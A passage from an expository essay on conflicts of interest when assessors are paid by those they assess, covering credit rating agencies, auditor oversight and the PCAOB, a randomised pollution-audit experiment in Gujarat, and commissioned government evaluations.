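In the model, an issuer can pay for a false "good" rating because investors who believe it will buy more of the bond, at a higher price, than they would without a rating. The larger these investors' share of the market, the more the issuer can offer. Bolton and colleagues expect ratings inflation to be worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults occur to expose false ratings. More precise information has mixed effects because it makes a false rating easier to catch but also makes trusting investors pay more for a well-rated bond.

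Their model probably overstates the effect of reputation. It assumes that after a default investors can always tell whether the agency lied, which the economists call somewhat extreme. It also treats an agency as one decision-maker, whereas a manager who loses a client suffers this year, and the damage to the firm's name may fall on a successor. When clients come back, *G* also includes more than one fee. In a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), the SEC found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. It also found that senior analytical managers joined discussions of fees, and one wrote that colleagues had disagreed with an analyst because they thought the analyst's view would hurt business.

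Exposure is an even bigger problem for the ministry's 100,000 jobs. Investors learn something about a rating when the bond eventually pays or defaults, but nobody observes how many trainees would have found work without the course. A supplier who reported 55,000 jobs when the evidence supported 40,000 might never be found out. With *p* near zero, even a very valuable reputation gives little protection.

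One remedy is to reduce *G*. In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay for certain ratings in advance, whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues find that upfront payment makes the agency truthful in their model, and that a ban on suppressing unwelcome ratings would also stop ratings shopping. They warn, however, that an agency that earns the same fee for any answer has less reason to spend money on finding the right one. A later version of their paper adds oversight of the agencies' methods as a remedy.

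### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests whether charging issuers affected S&P's ratings by comparing them with Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, while S&P charged investors until July 1974 and issuers after that. Comparing ratings of the same bond controls for changes in the economy that affected both agencies.

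S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, then rose until the two no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, the equivalent of one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, typically saving issuers $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. It occurred only among bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

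This is the most direct evidence that changing the payer changes the judgement, and the effect was concentrated among lucrative bonds, as one would expect from a conflict of interest. The comparison doesn't establish which grades were more accurate. S&P might have been too harsh while investors paid, since subscribers worried about losses might prefer harsh grades. Something else that affected S&P but not Moody's in 1974 could also have contributed, because the comparison rules out only influences the two agencies shared.

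The strongest evidence against this view comes from default records. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after the same switches to charging issuers, agencies' ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to those of agencies still charging investors. The higher grades may therefore have reflected better information, perhaps because an issuer shows more of its plans to an agency it has hired.

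Both accounts could be true. An agency might learn more from a paying client, which could improve its forecasts overall, and still round doubtful ratings up in the client's favour. Evidence from more recent ratings is less favourable to the issuer-pays model. A 2013 study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, cited in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013), found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and less timely.

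### A rival paid by issuers and a rival paid by investors

For years regulators and investors' groups hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings across industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller share of the market. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others.

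Where Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher grades, which matched bond prices less closely. S&P's grades also predicted default less well. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had simply grown where ratings were already becoming less reliable. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so companies there do not seem to have been harder to judge. To rule out the possibility that Fitch's share was responding to later events, they also predicted its share of each industry from its position in 1995 alone. Ratings shopping fits the results poorly,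 because S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers weren't dropping them. Becker and Milbourn prefer a reputational explanation. If a new competitor takes some of an agency's future profits, the agency has less to lose from a bad name, which means a smaller *L* in the terms used above.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result. They use the same measure, Fitch's market share, and report that its apparent effect on ratings disappears once they control for unobserved differences between industries. If they are right, Fitch had a larger market share in industries whose ratings were higher for other reasons. Neither study provides much evidence on the effect of issuer payment, since issuers paid all three agencies throughout.

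A 2014 study by Han Xia comes closer, because the rival in it was Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid. Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. As Griffin and colleagues report, S&P's ratings improved, especially for companies that outsiders find hard to assess. An investor-paid rival doesn't compete for the issuer's fee, so the issuer can't threaten to take its business there. Investors can also check S&P's ratings against the rival's published ones. Such a rival would therefore raise *p* without lowering *L*.

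Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, though. If it chose companies that were attracting more investor attention, S&P might have rated them more carefully anyway. The comparison also can't separate the effect of who paid Egan-Jones from the effect of adding any second opinion that the issuer didn't control. The distinction may matter little to a government buying AI assessments, because an assessor paid by parliament would bring both a different payer and a second opinion that the developer didn't control.

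### Adjustments to the model

The worst rating failures came in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which few investors could analyse for themselves. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the pool is mediocre. AAA tranches pay the least interest, so the bank that arranges the deal wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible. An agency can therefore cater to the bank by allowing a larger AAA tranche, without giving any tranche a higher grade.

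*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses data on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, including the share of each deal that S&P's own model allowed to be rated AAA. Analysts could depart from the model. The details here come from the paper's 2009 draft. It found that 84% of the departures were upward, and that the AAA tranche averaged 12.1 percentage points more of the deal than the model allowed. Deals that did badly in the model gained most. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be rated AAA and analysts added another 26.8%, while in the top fifth the model allowed about 85% and analysts added essentially nothing.

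Analysts are supposed to use judgement, and they could have good reason to go above the model's result if the model left something out. Griffin and Tang checked whether the CDO manager's experience, insurance or extra collateral explained the adjustments, and found that none of them did. If analysts had known something reassuring, the adjusted deals should also have done better later, but S&P downgraded them more.

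The agency also departed from its own published default standards. Until the end of March 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. New deals began to comply around the start of April 2007. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model's output and published standards, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, and that the difference was worth about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

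The agencies said that nobody had foreseen the collapse in house prices. That and fraud in the underlying mortgages may explain why the model's output was too optimistic, but neither explains why analysts were more generous than the model. The study doesn't link any adjustment to a fee, however. Issuers paid for every rating in the sample, and the analysts may sincerely have thought the model too harsh on weaker deals. According to the 2009 draft, the SEC went through more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

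Griffin and colleagues tested catering more directly on 716 CDOs for which they had the assumptions of both S&P and Moody's. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying loans were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet in nearly all cases both rated the same tranche AAA, which they achieved by adjusting the size of the AAA tranche. When Moody's assumptions implied an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's, S&P raised its own by about 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's raised its own by about 3.5%.

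The agencies didn't share their assumptions with each other, but the banker could tell each what the other was likely to allow. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one especially doubtful deal, and that the banker then went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

Among 2,790 CDOs, tranches rated AAA by two agencies did worse than tranches rated AAA by only one, although investors had accepted lower interest on them. This is strong evidence that issuers weren't just shopping among honest agencies, because a tranche that had passed two independent tests should have been safer. Griffin and colleagues are more cautious about whether agencies catered to issuers by adjusting their ratings, since an agency might have adjusted toward a competitor that really did know more. But both agencies'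 adjustments predicted later downgrades, and the agency that had first judged a deal's collateral riskier later downgraded the deal further. Griffin and colleagues add that shopping and catering aren't fully separate, because an agency feels pressure to cater only if the issuer can shop.

### Ratings as opinions

A lawsuit can also add to *L*, but US law long kept that part small for rating agencies. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the document that a company files before selling securities to the public, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its underwriters and any expert who has consented to be named as certifying part of the document. This includes auditors, but SEC Rule 436(g) exempted recognised rating agencies.

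Outside section 11, the agencies argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, and that the First Amendment protects it as it protects a newspaper's financial commentary. Courts have often agreed. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's suit over Moody's unfavourable comments on its bonds. But in 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply the defence to ratings that the agencies had supplied only to a select group of investors, not to the public at large. Up to the crisis the agencies had won most of the cases against them, according to a review by the law professor Frank Partnoy that Bolton and colleagues cite.

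Even without the constitutional argument, an opinion is hard to attack in court, because a wrong opinion isn't a lie if the person who gave it believed it. Whalen describes a suit by pension funds that had put $5 billion into mortgage securities connected with the lender Thornburg Mortgage. It failed because the funds couldn't show that the agencies knew their ratings were false. If Moore and colleagues are right that most biased assessors think they are being fair, such a test will miss most of the bias.

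In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to change rating agencies' incentives. One provision made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. Another, section 939G, cancelled Rule 436(g), so that an agency named in an offering document would face the same liability as an auditor.

The agencies responded by refusing consent. This caused little trouble for most corporate bonds, because issuers could leave the rating out of the document and let investors learn it elsewhere. But the SEC's rules required ratings to appear in documents for many publicly sold asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid from pools of loans such as car loans. Without the agencies' consent, issuers of these securities could not comply. Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help, and in July 2010 SEC staff said they would not recommend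 action against issuers who left the ratings out. They gave this relief for six months and then extended it indefinitely.

Section 939G thus took ratings out of offering documents without making the agencies liable for them. The agencies would be liable only if they consented, which they could refuse to do, and investors still wanted the ratings enough to buy without that consent. Auditors can't avoid liability this way, because a company can't sell securities to the public without audited accounts and its auditor's consent. Governments also tried to hold the agencies liable through civil suits, including one by the United States against S&P, but these had their own complications.

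### Who pays in 2026

Issuers still pay for most ratings in 2026, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominate the business. Dodd-Frank had the SEC study whether a board should assign raters to deals, but the agencies still compete for issuers' business. Egan-Jones now also takes fees from issuers. In 2022 the SEC penalised the firm and its chief executive because he had helped decide a client's rating while also taking part in sales to that client.

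Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers' shopping for ratings has led agencies to rate debt too highly, but doubts that barring issuers from choosing and paying agencies would make ratings accurate. A ban would remove an incentive to inflate ratings without creating one to make them accurate. Bolton and colleagues give a similar warning about upfront fees. Lucas suggests that revenue from investors might create an incentive for accuracy.

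Assessors paid by investors can be biased too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants who rated companies on behalf of investors tended to give ratings that suited the client's position. This tendency was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to examine the rating closely. The pattern held for both higher-risk and lower-risk companies, though the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

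## Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

Changing who pays an assessor may not make it neutral if the client still chooses it and nobody else sees how it did the work. Reformers have mostly tried to change payment, selection and outside checks one at a time. A field experiment in India changed all three at once and measured the result.

### Audit committees

Before 2002, the executives who prepared a company's accounts often chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took away that power. US stock exchanges may now list a company only if its audit committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The auditor reports to the committee, which also settles disputes between the auditor and management. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company. The company must pay the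 auditor whatever fee the committee sets, so a finance chief can't punish the auditor by cutting it.

This is a partial fix, because the company still pays the auditor. Critics add that the company also pays the committee members their directors' fees, and that existing directors nominated most of them to the board. The members are supposed to represent the shareholders, but overstated profits help any shareholder who is about to sell. The people who buy the shares bear the loss and have no say in choosing the auditor.

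Executives have also kept some informal influence. For a study published in 2010, Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors, many of whom said that management still had the most influence over hiring and dismissing audit firms. These are impressions rather than a count of decisions, but they are plausible, because audit committee members work part-time and the finance chief is best placed to tell them whether the auditor is doing a good job.

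### Pollution audits that the polluter bought

The Indian state of Gujarat had a system much like the one section 301 was meant to improve, except that the auditors measured pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how it worked and report an experiment that changed it. They wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally altered the incentives of auditors hired by the party they audit.

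In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, which thought official inspections were failing, ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year for about a day each time. The auditor sampled the waste water and the gases from the boiler chimney, then sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

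The court's rules included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The prices also suggested this. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants that disclosed what they paid had paid 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, an auditor who took every sample would lose money. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same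 team's report to the study's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

### The experiment

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before.

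Under the new scheme, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers asked certified audit firms to volunteer, received more offers than they needed, and assigned firms to plants at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool raised for the study, so no plant paid its own auditor. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, which covered the average cost of a full audit and left a small profit.

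The scheme also included backchecks, in which engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew backchecks would happen, but not where or when. The colleges were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

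Sampling one reading in five is effective against an auditor who cheats often. An auditor who invents the results of a single visit has a one-in-five chance of a backcheck on that visit. The chance that at least one invented visit gets a backcheck rises to 67% for five visits and about 99% for twenty. In the condition for shading a rating, *G* greater than *p* × *L*, backchecks therefore raise *p* steeply for a habitual offender but only modestly for someone who cheats once for an important client.

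A single mismatch proves little, though, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The researchers therefore scored each auditor by the average gap between their readings and the backchecks. In the first year the scores carried no stated penalty. In the second year they determined pay, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. The formula averages positive and negative gaps, so an auditor who understated one pollutant and overstated another could still score well.

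### What the auditors reported

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some of the plants that were still choosing their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both schemes.

The limit for suspended particulate matter, which is soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the figure was 59% according to the backchecks. Most of the false readings were just under the limit, so the plants appeared to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

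| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits compared with backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and backchecks, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | about 0.09 too low |

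The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings spread, was 203 milligrams per litre for organic pollution in waste water that received no further treatment. The legal limit was 30. A gap of 0.30 standard deviations would leave about 60 milligrams per litre of that pollution unreported, which is twice the limit.

The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by roughly 80% and the average understatement by 70%. Better auditors do not explain the drop, because nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both schemes at the same time, and these firms reported a pollutant as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new scheme. The gap between each reading and its backcheck, a stricter measure, was also smaller for the same firms under the new scheme, but this comparison rests on fewer readings and is not statistically significant.

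Under both schemes, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year. The main results held up when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that failed to file, although some estimates became less precise.

### What the plants did

The audits were meant to cut pollution, so the researchers had every plant's emissions measured again about six months after the last audit visits. Plants in the new scheme emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

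The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for plants far above the limit. Around a tenth of the plants had lost one or the other at least once in the year before the study. An honest report carried less risk for a plant slightly over the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few plants in the old scheme with extremely high readings, and it shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They argue against capping, because those plants had long records of violations.

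The report to the funder puts the extra cost at about $400 per plant per year for doing the audits properly and $180 for the backchecks. It values the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, using pollution charges from China and Colombia. Duflo and colleagues call both the cost and benefit estimates tentative and say they can't rule out that there was no net benefit to society.

In a parallel experiment, retired staff of the regulator carried out extra official inspections. Plants in that group received 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and more than twice as many citations. In a preliminary analysis, their pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect similar in size to that of repairing the audits, so it doesn't show that repairing audits works better than adding inspectors. The citations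 did not lead to significantly more of the costly penalties, which may be why plants didn't respond more.

### Which part did the work

Every plant in the new scheme got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the backchecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers say that 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, the threat of backchecks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. If nobody checked the audits, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. And even an auditor whom the plant can't dismiss will skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it.

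Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the new scheme. Reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, while plants in the old scheme showed no such jump. This comparison depends on getting the underlying trends right, and anything else that changed in the new scheme that January could also have caused the jump. The second finding is that auditors who had recently had an unannounced backcheck at a plant in the old scheme reported more accurately at other plants in that scheme, perhaps because they realised they might be checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

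The misreporting in Gujarat was also deliberate, unlike the kind that Moore and colleagues describe. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up, and money and surveillance can persuade that person to stop. The experiment is weaker evidence about assessors who sincerely believe their slanted conclusions, though random assignment would at least give them less reason to identify with the client.

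Backchecks also need something a second team can measure. In the ministry's training programme, somebody could phone a random sample of trainees to check whether they have the jobs shown in the records. That would test the 100,000 figure but not the 40,000. A second assessor could only estimate the 40,000 again from the same evidence and see whether the answers agree.

Gujarat kept part of the reform. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

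### A board to assign rating agencies

While the Gujarat experiment was running, the US Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings. In May 2010 it adopted, by 64 votes to 35, an amendment from Senator Al Franken that would have set up a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority. The board would have picked the agency that gave a structured product, such as a CDO, its initial rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought further ratings from any agency it liked.

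Senators and representatives negotiating the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with section 939F. This told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the SEC determines is necessary or appropriate", which left the agency free to decide that none was. The staff's study, the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), came out in December of that year with a note on the cover that the Commission itself had expressed no view. The law firm Orrick summarises the three options that it analysed:

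- setting up an assignment system;
- strengthening an existing rule, 17g-5, under which agencies that the issuer has not hired can see the information given to the agency it did hire, and so publish ratings of their own;
- finding other ways of paying agencies that reward accuracy.

The staff recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. No assignment rule followed.

The SEC does not appear to have published a formal decision against the board, so its reasons have to be inferred from the debate around the study. Opponents argued that a board might send a complicated deal to an agency that didn't understand it, that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might think the government had approved an assigned rating. The last objection had some force in 2012, because Dodd-Frank had also required regulators to stop relying on ratings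 in their own rules.

The incentives argument, which is also Lucas's objection to banning issuer pay, is the hardest to answer. In Gujarat, backchecks could show within weeks which auditors were accurate, but a rating agency's forecasts take years to test. So few highly rated bonds default in normal times that a careless agency could look as good as a careful one for a decade. A board that wanted to send more deals to agencies with better records would have little to rank them by until the next crisis.

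### Changing the audit firm by law

Mandatory rotation lets a company choose its auditor but limits how long it can keep the same one. If an audit firm must leave after ten years whatever it does, it has less future income from that client to protect in the ninth. The incoming firm will also read its predecessor's work, and so acts as a check on that work.

Since June 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm may not return for four years. Italy has had a nine-year limit for listed companies since the 1970s. In 2015 Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and two colleagues found that new auditors there charged about 16% less than normal in the first year but more than recovered the discount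 later. They also found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change, while the new firm was still getting to know the company, than in later years.

The United States considered requiring companies to rotate auditors and decided against it. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour during the Sarbanes-Oxley debate, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress only asked its audit office for a study. The office reported in 2003 that most large accounting firms expected a new auditor's first-year costs to rise by more than 20%, and it advised waiting to see whether the other reforms worked. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011 and received hundreds of comments, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The Senate never took up the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the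 project anyway.

The cost estimates came from accounting firms, which had an interest in keeping their clients, though the Italian results suggest they were right about the learning period. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but they still fabricated readings. Rotation weakens a firm's tie to a particular client, but it doesn't change who chooses the auditor. A firm about to lose one client still wants the next, which may also prefer a lenient auditor.

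### Insurers as payers

After the Enron scandal, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that an insurer appoint and pay a company's auditor. The company would buy a policy from the insurer that compensated its shareholders for losses caused by misstated accounts, and would publish the premium and the amount of cover. A company with doubtful accounts would have to pay a higher premium or accept less cover, and investors could see which it had done.

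The insurer has an interest in accurate accounts because it pays claims whenever they turn out to be wrong, whether or not anyone can show that the auditor was careless. If a policy covers $100 million and a more thorough audit would cut the chance of a claim from 3% to 1%, that audit saves the insurer $2 million in expected claims, so it is worth buying at any extra cost below that.

Under Ronen's scheme, the insurer still pays only if somebody discovers the error. Before it sells the policy, the insurer wants the auditor to find every error, because it can then raise the premium or refuse cover. After the sale, it gains if an error stays hidden until the cover runs out, and the auditor works for the insurer. Large frauds are also hard to insure. Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, more than an insurer would readily cover for one client. The scheme remains a proposal.

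### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, the large US accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte's review of Andersen, published about a month after Enron went bankrupt, was favourable. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with inspections by the PCAOB, which visits firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

The inspectors choose most audits because they seem risky and some at random. They read the working papers and question the auditors. They don't re-examine the company itself, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat went back and repeated the auditors' measurements. A serious finding means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still be correct. The public part of the report describes the faulty audits without naming the companies. Criticisms of an audit firm's internal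 quality control stay confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

The inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and about 39% of those they examined in 2024. These rates overstate how common bad audits are, because the inspectors choose audits they think are more likely to have problems.

An inspection, like a backcheck, is useful only if the firm doesn't know in advance which cases will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They got the lists through former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired and a contact still at the PCAOB. They then used the lists to review and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019.

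Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tried to measure whether inspections make audits better. Some countries, including China, refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even when the auditors' clients had shares listed in the United States. Lamoreaux compared foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious faults in a company's safeguards against error. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managing their earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the results reflect national differences.

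When China finally admitted US audit inspectors in 2022, they found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed at KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. There was no earlier inspection for comparison, but the result is what one would expect of firms that nobody outside had been checking.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) studied audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. US auditors of larger companies have to give an opinion on these controls as well as on the accounts. At the eight largest audit firms, PCAOB inspectors found that 15% of the internal control audits they examined in 2010 (46 of 309) lacked enough evidence for the opinion, rising to 22% the following year. DeFond and Lennox compared these rates across firms and years. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's internal control audits,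 the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were in fact misstated. It also charged higher fees, which suggests it was doing more work.

Auditors who issue more warnings may just be protecting themselves, so the link with actual misstatements is the more convincing result. Neither study was randomised, but together with the evidence from Gujarat they make a fair case that checking assessors changes what they report, even when the client still chooses and pays them, as US companies do with their auditors.

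### Who pays the inspectors

Audit firms pay little of the cost of their own inspections. Most of the money comes from an accounting support fee, which the PCAOB charges to public companies, roughly in proportion to their market value, and to securities brokers and dealers. The 2026 fee was $306 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). As with the central pool in Gujarat, a company can't refuse to pay because it dislikes what the inspectors found.

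However, the SEC appoints the board and approves its budget every year, so the PCAOB depends on the SEC instead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive the Senate's rules for budget bills. That July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. Atkins has said that the support fee "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers.

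The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, $37.6 million less than in 2025. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% less than its 2025 budget.

In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman of the PCAOB, along with three other new board members. Logothetis spent forty years at the accounting firm EY and was the lead partner for several of its largest clients before he retired in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Inspectors need to know how audits work, and the people who know are mostly former auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley allows such appointments, but it limits the board to two accountants out of five members and requires an accountant who becomes chairman to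 have been out of practice for at least five years.

The SEC is also building its own team to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests this may shift the main responsibility for punishing them away from the PCAOB. The SEC's chief accountant has pointed out a practical reason for such a shift, which is that the law keeps PCAOB cases confidential until they end, so accounting firms drag them out to delay the publicity.

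In June 2026, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul PCAOB inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB had already asked the public how its reports should look if inspectors concentrated more on each firm's quality control system, and whether automation and AI could help inspectors (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). In the five-year plan it approved in November, the PCAOB promises to find audit failures faster and to aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm.

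Reviewing a firm's systems covers more audits for the same money, but it is less like a backcheck. A firm can have good procedures on paper and a partner who ignores them for an important client, as Andersen's senior managers did when they overruled their own experts on Enron. Lamoreaux, DeFond and Lennox studied inspectors who opened the files of individual audits, so their results give little guidance on how well a system-level review would work.

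## When the party that pays is a government

There is a good objection to applying the precedents of auditing and credit rating when the payer is a government. A borrower pays for a rating that other people will act on, so an inflated grade usually saves it money. A government often pays for advice that it will act on itself, and since wrong advice leads to wrong decisions, it should want the truth. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), a survey of academics who had evaluated British policies for the government, states this objection before testing it. It argues that biased research defeats the purpose of an evaluation, and that an attempt to pressure researchers could, if it became public, cause worse publicity than a negative report.

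### Who in a government wants the truth

Suppose the ministry's training programme cost $400 million, and a wage subsidy could create jobs for $6,000 each. The programme cost $4,000 per job if it created 100,000 jobs, but $10,000 per job if it created 40,000. If the true number is 40,000, a minister who believes it is 100,000 will put next year's money into the programme, even though the subsidy would create more jobs. A minister who wants as many people in work as possible and hasn't yet chosen between the two schemes therefore has good reason to pay for an accurate estimate.

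The objection holds for that minister, and governments commission a lot of work under similar conditions. A treasury that wants to know how much cash it needs next month gains nothing from a flattering answer. In such cases the decision is still open, a mistake would hurt the reader, and no outsiders need to be persuaded.

The minister who has already announced 100,000 jobs is in a different position. A report that finds only 40,000 would embarrass the minister immediately, while taxpayers would pay for expanding a weak programme over several years, perhaps under another minister. The directorate that runs the training may sign the assessor's contract, and its budget depends on the result. Parliament and the public want the truth, but they don't choose the assessor. A government as a whole can therefore want an honest answer even when nobody in it who deals with the assessor does.

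The academics in the GV314 survey described much the same split. They got on best with research officials, some of whom saw themselves as protecting the work from their own colleagues. Policy officials were harder to deal with. People who ran a programme sometimes sat on the committee overseeing its evaluation, and one researcher had to discuss a critical report in front of people whose livelihoods depended on the scheme being evaluated. Only 4% of respondents agreed that ministers would act on social research that ran counter to their views, and 71% disagreed. The survey covered only researchers' opinions of ministers, not what ministers did.

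### What happens to commissioned research

The GV314 Group asked academics about three stages of a project: setting the questions, managing the work and drafting the report. It received 204 replies, from 57% of those it contacted.

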